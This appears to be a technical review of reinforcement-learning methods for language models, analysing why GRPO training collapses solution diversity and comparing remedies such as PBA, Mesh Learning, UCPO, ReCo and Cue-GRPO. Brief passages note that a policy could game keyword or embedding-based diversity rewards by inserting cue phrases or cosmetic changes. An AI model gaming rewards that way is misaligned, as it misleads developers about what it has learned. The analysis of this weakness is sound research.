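Overtraining on its own does not explain why coverage falls, because raising a problem's success rate from 0.9 to 0.99 leaves its pass@256 at 1. The updates must therefore lower pass@256 on other problems, which they affect through the shared weights.

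### How one solution spreads to related problems

Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse*, analyse that route by grouping outputs by reasoning pattern. They call sharpening moderate if no correct pattern loses probability, and over-sharpening if any does. The optimum under a KL penalty is always moderate, since it multiplies the probability of every correct pattern by the same factor. But when training uses a finite group of rollouts, a correct pattern can still lose probability.

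Fan and colleagues derive the policy that would be best if the sampled group were the only evidence. This policy multiplies each pattern's reference probability by exp(NA/(βG)), where N is the number of times the pattern appears among the G rollouts and A is its advantage, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A pattern missing from the group has N = 0, so only the rescaling affects it. They prove that a missing pattern must lose probability if every correct pattern in the group was more likely than every wrong one, which is typical of problems the model already solves. The earlier example meets this condition. Solution B fell from 0.05 to 0.039 because the group contained only copies of solution A and rare wrong answers.

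When two problems are related, for example because they rely on the same theorem, an update on the first also changes the logits on the second. Under simplifying assumptions about how gradients align, a solution that appeared in the first problem's rollouts can get a larger logit increase on the second problem than an equally correct solution that did not appear. The difference is largest when rewarding one solution does little to raise the logits of the others.

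In real models, an update made in one context also affects others. Tomihari measured the internal vectors from which two models compute their logits. Across different inputs, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. When the vectors for two contexts point in broadly the same direction, rewarding a token in one context changes the output layer so that the token's logit rises more than any other token's in the second context, whether or not the token is appropriate there.

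Fan and colleagues' experiment to show coupling is less convincing. They used a small classifier that could label an input "Cat", "Dog", "Persian" or "Siamese". They trained it only on a Persian cat and rewarded both "Cat" and "Persian". It always settled on one of the two, and early sampling noise determined which. Larger groups delayed this but did not prevent it. The classifier also became less likely to label a Siamese cat "Siamese", and the decline was faster when the two inputs were more alike. But "Siamese" counted as a wrong answer for the Persian input, so this decline need not come from a correct answer being absent from the sample. The classifier learned to avoid "Siamese" for the Persian input, and this carried over to the Siamese input, where the label was correct.

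Fan and colleagues' main remedy, inverse-success advantage calibration, multiplies the advantage of each correct rollout by the number of failures in its group. With one success in eight, GRPO's advantage of 2.65 becomes 18.5; with seven successes, it stays at 0.38. On six mathematics benchmarks, the method beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.6 points in average accuracy and 1.9 to 2.4 points in pass@8, using Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. They report each method's peak performance across checkpoints, which hides any decline late in training, and eight attempts are too few to show whether rare solutions survived.

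A second remedy is to train another network to recognise outputs the policy has already produced often, and to subtract part of that network's logits from the policy's during sampling. Adding this to the first remedy and DAPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's pass@8 by 0.4 to 1.2 points, but made generating rollouts about five times slower.

Yuan and colleagues reduce the weight of positive rewards, while Fan and colleagues increase it on hard problems. Both methods shift training away from problems that the model already solves.

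### Borderline problems

Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, predicts that training can raise a model's pass@1 on easy prompts while lowering its pass@256 on borderline ones, which Zhou calls pass@k inversion. The prediction assumes that each prompt has two kinds of answer, a correct one with probability w and a wrong one, and that training eventually leaves only one kind. If only the wrong kind remains, pass@k on that prompt falls from 1 − (1 − w)^k to zero. At w = 0.01, the drop is 0.01 at k = 1 but 0.92 at k = 256.

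At w = 0.01, 92 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer and give GRPO no reward signal. The few groups with a correct answer reinforce it, so in the two-answer model, updates on the prompt still raise w on average. When the policy commits to the wrong answer, the cause must be chance or updates on other prompts, which can make the policy more certain before the correct answer has appeared often enough. Zhou's proof assumes that the policy has committed to the wrong answer and derives only the effect on pass@k.

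Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, with three random seeds. Prompts counted as borderline if the base model solved them in fewer than 10 per cent of attempts but had a pass@256 above 0.4, which implies a success rate of at least 0.2 per cent. In a study of 3,000 prompts, GRPO lowered pass@256 on the borderline ones by 39 points, as predicted. This loss is hard to reconcile with the paper's other figures. GRPO lost an average of 654 borderline prompts, yet the count for all prompts is 201, and pass@256 on the whole test set fell by less than a point. These figures cannot all be right unless they refer to different sets of prompts.

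Zhou's intervention, Per-Problem Base Anchoring (PBA), samples eight answers to each training prompt from the base model. If at least one is correct, the prompt is used for ordinary GRPO. Otherwise it gets no reward, only a KL penalty for diverging from the base model. This rule protected about 70 per cent of prompts. The table compares single training runs, with scores in per cent. The GRPO and PBA scores match those from the 3,000-prompt study, while the base model's are from the Omni-MATH test set.

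| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| GRPO, 1,000 steps | 25.0 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, stopped at step 300 | 25.0 | 70.2 |
| KL penalty on every prompt | 23.8 | 70.3 |
| Protecting a random 70% of prompts | 22.4 | 69.7 |
| Leaving out the prompts that PBA protects | 26.7 | 70.5 |
| PBA | 28.8 | 73.2 |

On the Omni-MATH test set, PBA beat GRPO by an average of 3.8 points at pass@1 and 4.7 points at pass@256 over three seeds, with little variation between seeds. Leaving the protected prompts out of training produced nearly half of each gain. The run that stopped at step 300 supports the overtraining account, since the remaining 700 steps did not improve pass@1 and lowered coverage by almost two points.

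PBA and BBG treat hard prompts in opposite ways. PBA withholds reward from prompts that the base model failed in all eight attempts, while BBG gives its largest weight to prompts that the current policy failed in all eight attempts. But both kept pass@256 at or above the base model's. This may be because updates on easy prompts cause the damage, and the damage occurs on borderline prompts. BBG removes many of those updates, and PBA keeps them from shifting the policy on borderline prompts. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same model and data, so this remains a conjecture.

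### Does training end on a single strategy?

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* describes a more serious failure, in which accuracy rises for a long time and then drops abruptly. The paper reports such drops with GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, and also with KL and Jensen–Shannon penalties. It attributes them to the model losing all but one strategy.

The paper groups texts into strategies by how they respond to training. Rewarding text j changes the log-probability of text i by an amount proportional to K_ij, the dot product of the gradients of their log-probabilities. Two texts are neighbours if their K_ij is positive and updates on every other examined text affect them almost equally. Texts with exactly the same neighbours form one strategy.

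On MATH500, K was much larger between solutions that a language model judged to use the same method than between solutions using different methods, where it was small or negative. This is evidence for the one-logit models, which assume that rewarding one wording of a method also makes its other wordings more likely. The definition of a strategy may still separate texts that share a method. The proof assumes that gradient size is proportional to text length, so a short and a long version of one argument could respond too differently to count as the same strategy.

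Two theorems carry the argument. According to the first, as long as accuracy stays between 0 and 1, training will very probably put almost all of a prompt's probability on one strategy, after far fewer steps than an answer has tokens. The second gives a minimum number of usable strategies over a whole test set, proportional to

s × N^(P − γ)

where s is the smallest number of strategies that any problem had at the start, N is the number of problems, P is the accuracy, and γ limits how often an answer to one problem is also the correct answer to another. The paper concludes that training removes strategies until too few remain to sustain the accuracy, which then collapses.

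The proof of the first theorem defines each strategy's fitness as the average push it receives from updates across the training data, and treats that fitness as nearly constant while the strategies compete. This requires nearly constant advantages, but the proof bounds only the changes that clipping causes. Advantages also change with accuracy. As correct strategies gain probability, their advantage shrinks and the competition slows, as in the one-logit model.

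Two of the proof's estimates also seem to conflict. In one lemma, each step changes a text's probability by a relative amount on the order of the learning rate. The gradient sizes in another lemma suggest that this change is on the order of the learning rate times the square of the text's length. For a 1,000-token answer and a learning rate of one in a million, the first estimate is about one in a million and the second is about one, which is too large for the small-step approximations the proof relies on.

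The two theorems can both be true, because the first concerns one prompt and the second counts strategies across the test set. A model with one strategy for each of 500 problems still has 500 strategies. If each problem started with four strategies, and we take γ as zero and the unstated constant of proportionality as 1, the second theorem requires more than 500 only when accuracy exceeds 78 per cent. A model can also be both accurate and extremely concentrated. Every colouring that GPT-5.6 Sol gave in the graph-colouring test was valid, although 95 per cent of pairs were identical.

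The researchers checked the second theorem on working models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, and all of them had more strategies than the theorem's minimum. This does not show that a model would fail below that minimum. GPQA, the multiple-choice science test, did not follow the collapse pattern. The researchers attribute this to its four-option format, in which different questions often have the same answer, so the second theorem does not apply. Another possible explanation is that concentration does not cause the collapse in accuracy.

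For early warning, the paper proposes the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI):

MEI = |Σ v_i|² / Σ |v_i|²

Here v_i is the gradient of rollout i's log-probability with respect to the logits. MEI is about 1 when the gradients are unrelated and equals the number of rollouts when they are identical. The alarm threshold is 1.013, based on variation in two models before reinforcement learning. In a GRPO run, MEI crossed this threshold early, then surged before accuracy fell. With 16 rollouts of similar gradient size, 1.013 corresponds to an average pairwise similarity below 0.001, so the alarm responds to a very slight change and gives little indication of when a collapse will happen. MEI might also rise because the rollouts have become repetitive or have broken down in the same way.

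The proposed prevention, Mesh Learning, uses a stronger language model before training to write four short descriptions of possible methods for each problem. Each description prompts its own group of rollouts. A balancing term then compares how much the average log-probability of each method's correct solutions has risen since training began. It pushes up methods that have gained less than the others and holds back those that have gained more, but does not oppose a rise shared by all of them. The table gives Qwen3-4B's average accuracy over four attempts, in per cent.

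| Training | AIME 2026 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 21.6 | 62.5 | 13.7 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with method descriptions only | 43.3 | 40.0 | 81.6 | 37.8 |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7 | 48.3 | 86.8 | 47.9 |

The lead on AIME 2026 is 16 more correct answers out of 120. At 128 attempts per problem, Mesh Learning led the other methods on that test by about 33 points. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it beat the best alternative by a smaller margin of 1.6 to 3.4 points. The second and third rows match to the decimal on three of the four tests, which is surprising for separate training runs. The untrained model's score on GPQA is well below the 25 per cent expected from guessing, so some of the improvement there probably comes from learning the answer format.

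Since the descriptions alone did not help, the balancing term seems to matter. But a method that keeps the model using several approaches could raise accuracy simply by exploring more, so its success does not confirm the theory of collapse.

### Where the losses appear first

Concentration first hurts users who search over many samples. On a problem the model rarely solves, a drop in the success rate that barely changes single-attempt accuracy can remove most of the chance of finding a correct answer in 256 attempts. This loss matters only to users who can recognise the rare correct answer, for instance by running tests or checking a proof, because a majority vote would have missed it even before the drop.

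Concentration also hinders further training. Fan and colleagues point out that a solution that has become very unlikely almost never appears in later rollouts, so rewards can rarely make it likely again. Petrenko and colleagues found that models trained with plain GRPO on one task did poorly when they moved to a second. A developer who plans several rounds of reinforcement learning therefore has more reason to stop early than one who will release the model after the first round.

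On tasks with many acceptable answers, a handful of samples can be enough to show the loss of diversity. Tomihari sampled several responses to open-ended prompts and found that they became more alike in meaning and style as GRPO training progressed, while rewards improved. A user who wants one reply may prefer the trained model, but it gives fewer distinct ideas when asked for ten. A user who asks for ten ideas is also worse off if the model's most common answer becomes unusable, as when d'Aliberti and colleagues removed a colour or an ingredient after the model had given its solutions.

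## Which changes to the training signal preserve several solutions, and at what cost?

GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same advantage, so the policy's common methods receive more total credit than its rare ones. Changing how training divides this credit acts more directly on solutions than protecting likely tokens (CaSP), relying on a reference model (MARA and DPH-RL), or controlling token entropy.

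### Dividing credit within a prompt

Suppose a group of eight rollouts contains four correct answers by method A, one correct answer by method B and three wrong answers. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of √(0.375/0.625), or 0.77, and each wrong one −1.29. Method A receives a total advantage of 3.10, and method B receives 0.77.

Dividing each correct rollout's advantage by the number of rollouts that share its method gives each method a total advantage of 0.77. This cuts the total for correct answers from 3.87 to 1.55, while the penalties still add up to 3.87. If the trainer scales the positive advantages back up to their old total, each method gets 1.94.

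Equal credit preserves the ratio of the two methods' probabilities rather than making them equally likely, because with one logit per method, it raises both logits by the same amount. But when B is absent from a group, only A receives credit. If B has a probability of 1/8, it is absent from 34 per cent of groups of eight, so A's probability still grows relative to B's on average, though more slowly than under GRPO.

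The table applies four published methods to the example. It assumes that every answer has 200 tokens, that the average token probability is 0.9 in A's solutions and 0.8 in B's, and that A's solutions are the most likely answers in the group and B's the least likely.

| Rule | How it compares answers | B's share of the positive credit |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | It does not compare them | 20% |
| ReCo, answer weights only | Average token probability | 22% |
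| Unlikeliness reward | Rank by text probability | 29% |
| UCPO | Text probability | 36% |
| Cue-GRPO | Groups based on keywords | 37% |
| Equal credit per method | Perfect grouping | 50% |

### Rewarding unlikely correct texts

He and colleagues, who found that GRPO almost never raised the probability of the rarest correct proofs, reduce the reward for correct answers that the policy already finds likely. They rank the G answers in a group from the most to the least probable and give a correct answer the reward

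1 − β(G − rank)/G

With β = 0.25 and eight rollouts, a correct answer receives a reward of 0.78 if it is the most likely of the eight and 1 if it is the least likely. Wrong answers still receive 0. The method skips groups in which every answer is correct, because dividing by the standard deviation would turn the small reward differences due to rank into full-sized rewards and penalties.

With this reward, the two-step GRPO run described earlier solved 8,065 of the training theorems instead of 8,008. Rare correct proofs became more likely to gain probability than common ones, reversing the earlier pattern. On held-out theorems, the success rate rose substantially when the model had many attempts and fell slightly when it had one or two.

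The unlikeliness reward treats every text as a separate answer. A long-winded version of a familiar proof can therefore rank as less likely than a short proof with a new idea and earn a higher reward.

### A penalty for an uneven split

Lochab and colleagues build an even split into the objective. Their method, uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), maximises

log m − τ KL(u ‖ q)

where m is the correct mass, q the within-correct distribution and u an equal division among all correct answers. The unique optimum gives no probability to wrong answers and the same probability to every correct one. Their argument for this target is robustness. If s of n correct answers become unusable, the even policy keeps a probability of at least 1 − s/n on the rest, and no other policy can guarantee as much.

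With one logit per answer, the exact gradient of this objective changes the log-ratio of two correct answers at the rate

(1 − τ − m)(q₁ − q₂)

At τ = 0.2, the value used in the main experiments, the likelier answer's lead grows until accuracy reaches 80 per cent and then shrinks.

The training rule is not the exact gradient. It multiplies the GRPO advantage of each of the n correct rollouts by n times

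(1 − τ)/n + τ v_i / Σ v_j

where v_i is proportional to one over the text's probability. Once every rollout in a group is correct, GRPO's advantages are zero and the multiplier has nothing to act on, so the rule loses most of the late correction that the objective promises. For large groups and one logit per answer, it only slows the drift towards the likelier answer by a fifth. In a simulation by Lochab and colleagues, UCPO kept the correct outputs nearly equally likely, which is better than this calculation predicts.

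The probabilities of real texts differ enormously, which adds another difficulty. Under the table's assumptions, each of A's solutions is about 17 billion times as likely as B's, so the whole τ share goes to B's single rollout. Its advantage rises to 1.8 times its value under GRPO, while the advantages of A's solutions fall to 0.8 times theirs. If one of A's solutions happened to be the least likely text instead, B would get 16 per cent of the credit, less than under GRPO.

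### Reweighting answers and tokens together

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCo*, also start from the observation that likely answers appear more often in a group. Ideally, they would divide each answer's update by the number of copies expected among G rollouts, which is G times the answer's probability. Because that probability shrinks rapidly with length, they instead divide by G times the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities.

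This substitution removes most of the correction. A 200-token answer with an average token probability of 0.9 has a total probability of less than one in a billion, but the formula uses 0.9 as if it were the total, which implies 7.2 copies among eight rollouts. In the example, B's rollout gets only 12.5 per cent more weight than one of A's. The weights also apply to wrong answers, so unlikely ones get a stronger penalty.

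ReCo also changes how each token's update is weighted. GRPO multiplies the update by the ratio of the token's current probability p to its probability when it was sampled. ReCo uses the same ratio with p(1 − p) in place of p. If a token has moved from 0.90 to 0.95, GRPO's factor is 1.06 and ReCo's is 0.53, so ReCo shrinks the update as a token nears certainty. If it has moved from 0.50 to 0.55, the factors are 1.10 and 0.99. Both ratios equal 1 in the first update on a batch, so the change matters only in later updates on the same rollouts.

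The table gives average pass@64 on five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | ReCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 63.5 | 65.8 | 68.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 68.4 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7 | 46.2 | 57.5 |

On the Llama model, ReCo's 11-point lead over GRPO comes mostly from reducing performance less during training, since the untrained model still did better than both. ReCo's plotted curves are close to GRPO's at small k, so it seems to lose little single-attempt accuracy, though its rewards rose more slowly during training.

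On the smallest model, the answer weights alone raised pass@64 from 65.8 to 68.1 per cent, a surprisingly large gain for such a small change in relative credit. Part of the gain may come from a relatively stronger KL penalty. At an average token probability of 0.9, the weights shrink every reward update to about a seventh of its size but leave the KL penalty unchanged, which makes the penalty about seven times as strong relative to the reward. A GRPO run with a stronger KL penalty would show how much this contributes.

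### Grouping solutions by keywords

Cue-GRPO, the method in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (Cao, Wen and Chen, 2026), sorts the correct rollouts into groups before dividing the credit. A program looks for 27 kinds of cue, such as a square-root sign, the word "substitute" or the phrase "Case 1". It ignores cues found in more than three quarters of the correct rollouts for a prompt, then links two solutions if the cosine similarity of their cue counts is at least 0.5. Solutions connected by a chain of links form one group, even if those at the two ends have little in common.

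A group of n solutions gets total credit in proportion to n^(1 − α). Setting α = 0 divides credit as GRPO does, and α = 1 gives every group the same total. At the paper's setting of 0.8, A in the example would receive 2.20 and B 1.67. The implementation then raises all the multipliers by the same amount until the smallest is 1.05, which brings the totals to 3.25 and 1.93. This makes the positive credit about a third larger than under GRPO, so the method also changes the balance between rewards and penalties.

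Cao and colleagues trained several variants of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to separate these effects, using 1,000 problems with 64 rollouts each. The table shows pass@k percentages on 90 AIME problems, averaged over k from 1 to 128.

| Training | Average pass@k |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.64 |
| All positive advantages multiplied by 1.05 | 33.13 |
| Random groups | 34.09 |
| Keyword groups, total positive credit as in GRPO | 35.05 |
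| Cue-GRPO | 36.19 |

Random groups produced about 40 per cent of the gain, although they contain no information about solution methods. The keyword groups scored 2.10 points higher than the random groups. That gap is hard to interpret, because GRPO scored between 33.90 and 34.99 in three other runs, up to 2.35 points above its score here.

In the main comparison, Cue-GRPO scored 52.2 per cent on AIME at pass@256, against 47.8 per cent for GRPO, and its pass@1 was a point higher. Cue-GRPO solved eight problems that GRPO missed, and GRPO solved four that Cue-GRPO missed. If the two methods were equally good, an imbalance at least this large would occur about 39 per cent of the time. Repeating the comparison with two more random seeds gave more encouraging results. When pass@k was averaged up to 256 attempts, Cue-GRPO led in all three runs, by 1.90, 2.86 and 0.63 points, though the main comparison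 used the seed with the largest lead.

The program added 6 per cent to training time. UARL, an earlier method that uses a language model to group solutions by strategy, added 62 per cent in Cao and colleagues' version. The judge did worse than the keywords on AIME but better on a set of mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The keyword list suits competition mathematics and may miss methods used elsewhere. A policy could also earn extra credit by writing "plug in" or "Case 1" in an otherwise familiar solution.

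### Moving effort between prompts

Another family of methods changes how much each prompt counts. Training for pass@k instead of accuracy multiplies each prompt's gradient, by the chain rule, by k(1 − m)^(k−1), where m is the policy's success rate on that prompt. This is the same factor as in the overtraining argument. At k = 8, it is 0.06 for a prompt with m = 0.5 and 7.5 for one with m = 0.01, so the harder prompt's weight relative to the easier one is about 120 times what it is in accuracy training. The factor is below 1 for any prompt that the policy solves in more than about 26 per cent of attempts.

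The factor is the same for every correct answer to a prompt, so the pass@k objective, like accuracy, does not favour one correct method over another. With one logit per answer and a single prompt, training on either objective moves the policy through the same sequence of distributions, but at different speeds. In the earlier example with correct answers starting at probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1, the likelier one would still hold 83 per cent of the correct mass at 90 per cent accuracy. Pass@k training would rarely get that far, however, because at k = 8 and m = 0.9 the factor is less than one millionth. It preserves variety on easier prompts by almost ceasing to train on them, which also limits single-attempt accuracy.

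The trainer can estimate the gradient from n rollouts without knowing m. It gives each correct rollout credit equal to k times the fraction of sets of k − 1 other rollouts that contain no correct answer. With eight rollouts and k = 4, each rollout has 35 possible sets of three others. If it is the only correct rollout, all 35 sets contain no correct answer. In the example with five correct answers, only one of the 35 sets contains no correct answer, so each correct rollout gets 1/35 as much credit, whether it uses method A or method B.

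For graded rewards, a similar objective is max@k, the expected reward of the best of k answers. A rollout's credit is k times its average margin over the best of k − 1 others, where the margin is zero if the rollout does not beat them. If four rollouts earn 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, the expected best of two is 0.88, and the average margins are 0, 0.10, 0.37 and 0.47.

A trainer who optimises max@k should expect less consistent answers. Suppose one method always gets a reward of 0.6, and another gets 1 or 0 with equal probability. The second has a lower average reward, 0.5, but its expected best-of-four reward is 0.94. It is better for a user who can score four answers and pick the best, but worse for a user who takes a single answer.

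### Reducing the weight of easy prompts

*F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026) uses a gentler weight, multiplying every advantage in a group by (1 − success rate)^γ. At γ = 1, this reduces the advantages in a group of eight answers to 87.5 per cent of their original size if one answer is correct, and to 12.5 per cent if seven are. Correct answers to the same prompt still get the same weight.

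Their argument concerns groups that update the policy but contain no example of a rare correct method. If the correct mass is m and the rare method has probability r, a group of N rollouts does this with probability

(1 − r)^N − (m − r)^N − (1 − m)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare method is absent. The other two subtract the cases where the rollouts are all correct or all wrong, which give GRPO no signal. For m = 0.5 and r = 0.05, the probability of an update that misses the rare method is 45 per cent with two rollouts, 71 per cent with four, 66 per cent with eight and 19 per cent with 32. The risk is highest at common group sizes because very small groups often produce no update and large ones usually include the rare method. F-GRPO cannot detect a missing method, so it uses a high success rate as a sign that an update is likely to reinforce what the policy already does.

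With eight rollouts per prompt on Qwen2.5-7B, the weighting raised average pass@256 on mathematics from 64.1 to 70.3 per cent under GRPO and from 69.3 to 72.5 per cent under DAPO. In another test, on mazes that each had only one correct path, pass@k could still fall even though no prompt had alternative solutions to lose. This supports treating coverage of problems and variety of methods as separate targets, and F-GRPO acts directly only on coverage.

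### Rewarding variety in a set of answers

SetPO, the method of Li and colleagues, adds a diversity term to each advantage. A pretrained embedding model measures the similarity of every pair of rollouts, on a scale from 0 to 1. If c_i is rollout i's average similarity to the others, the diversity D of the group is the average of −log(1 + c_i). Each rollout's advantage becomes

A_i + λ(D of the whole group − D without rollout i)

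A rollout's reward rises if removing it would make the group less diverse, and falls if it mostly repeats the others. The logarithm makes the bonus most sensitive for answers that resemble few others.

Suppose that A's four solutions in the earlier example have a similarity of 1 to each other, and all other pairs have a similarity of 0. The diversity term is then −0.055 for each of A's rollouts and 0.053 for B's. At λ = 1, the advantage is 0.72 for each of A's rollouts and 0.83 for B's. But each of the three wrong answers also gets a diversity term of 0.053, because the formula rewards an answer for being different even if it is wrong.

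When every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO's advantages are zero, so only SetPO's diversity term remains, and it pushes the policy towards unusual errors. When every answer is correct, the term is useful because it keeps favouring rare solutions after the other methods have stopped. DAPO discards both kinds of group, so combining it with SetPO removes both the risk and the benefit.

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, adding SetPO raised average pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks from 47.2 to 52.8 per cent with GRPO, and from 51.7 to 53.8 per cent with DAPO. Higher single-attempt accuracy does not show that the model kept more methods, because the bonus may have raised accuracy by helping it explore. An embedding model can also treat a change of notation or tone as a new solution, so training with one can reward the policy for making such changes.

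Mode-conditioned training names a method in each prompt and rewards an answer only if it is correct and uses that method. The best policy then gives nearly all its probability to the requested method, but the samples still cover several methods if the user divides them among prompts that name different ones. Mesh Learning also used method descriptions, but they did not help without its balancing term.

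The approach depends on a checker that recognises methods. If the checker looks for keywords, the model can pass by adding them, and if the requests are arbitrary numbers, the model may learn a different style for each one. Forcing variety can also waste attempts. If one method solves a problem 90 per cent of the time and three others solve it 30 per cent of the time each, trying each method once gives an average success rate of 45 per cent. Four independent attempts with the best method are also more likely to include a success than one attempt with each of the four. Varied requests help when the usual method keeps failing on the same problems.

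### Starting from a more even policy

A trainer can broaden the policy before reinforcement learning begins, without changing the reward. RRV and colleagues did this by fine-tuning a model on its own correct solutions. This requires extra sampling to collect the solutions, plus a round of fine-tuning. The model can learn this way only from methods it already produces.

In a model with one logit per answer, starting with more even probabilities delays concentration but does not stop it. Suppose two correct answers begin with probabilities of 0.165 and 0.135 instead of 0.2 and 0.1, so that the likelier one has 55 per cent of the probability on correct answers instead of 67. Under plain policy gradient, its share reaches 63 per cent when accuracy is 90 per cent, and 75 per cent when accuracy is 99 per cent. From the less even start, its share was 83 and 93 per cent at the same accuracies. This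 fits Zhou and Li's Countdown result, in which broader fine-tuning data did not stop entropy from falling under GRPO.

### Results on the same models

Most of these methods have been compared only with their inventors' own GRPO runs. Lochab and colleagues ran a broader comparison, using several methods to train the same three models on the same 10,000 problems. Each pair of numbers in the table gives pass@1 and pass@64 in per cent, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks. Pass@K Training rewards a group of answers if at least one is correct, and the entropy method adds a bonus to the advantages of uncertain tokens.

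| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 41.75 / 74.81 | 47.38 / 79.69 | 34.05 / 68.37 |
| Pass@K Training | 35.07 / 77.86 | 42.66 / 79.92 | 28.79 / 71.13 |
| F-GRPO | 39.08 / 77.36 | 46.66 / 81.18 | 31.80 / 71.60 |
| Entropy-based advantages | 40.11 / 75.54 | 46.38 / 83.12 | 32.08 / 72.40 |
| UCPO | 39.71 / 78.27 | 47.62 / 83.30 | 33.94 / 73.19 |

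Pass@K Training lowered single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) by 4.7 to 6.7 points, as expected, because its objective nearly ignores easy prompts. An independent replication of F-GRPO confirmed that it raises success over many attempts, but found that it lowered pass@1 on all three models. Plyusov and colleagues report that pass@1 stayed the same or improved. UCPO had the best pass@64 on every model and lowered pass@1 by two points only on the smallest.

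UCPO's lead is less certain than it looks from the averages. On the smallest model, three AIME problems account for 2.0 of the 3.5 points it gains over GRPO at pass@64. The table gives one result per method, with no spread across training runs. It also leaves out the untrained models, so readers can't tell whether UCPO can still solve every problem they could. Lochab and colleagues chose τ = 0.2 because it gave the best pass@64 on these same benchmarks. At τ = 0.5, average pass@64 on the smallest model was one point below GRPO's. The entropy method, which never compares solutions, came within 0.2 points of UCPO on the distilled 7-billion-parameter model.

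To measure variety directly, Lochab and colleagues calculated the share of formulas in each correct solution that appeared in no other correct solution to the same problem. It averaged 21.5 per cent for UCPO, 18.2 for GRPO and 15.4 for an ordinary entropy bonus. But a formula counts as unique even if it differs from another only in a variable name. The share also tends to rise when a model has fewer correct solutions to compare, so a less accurate model can look more diverse.
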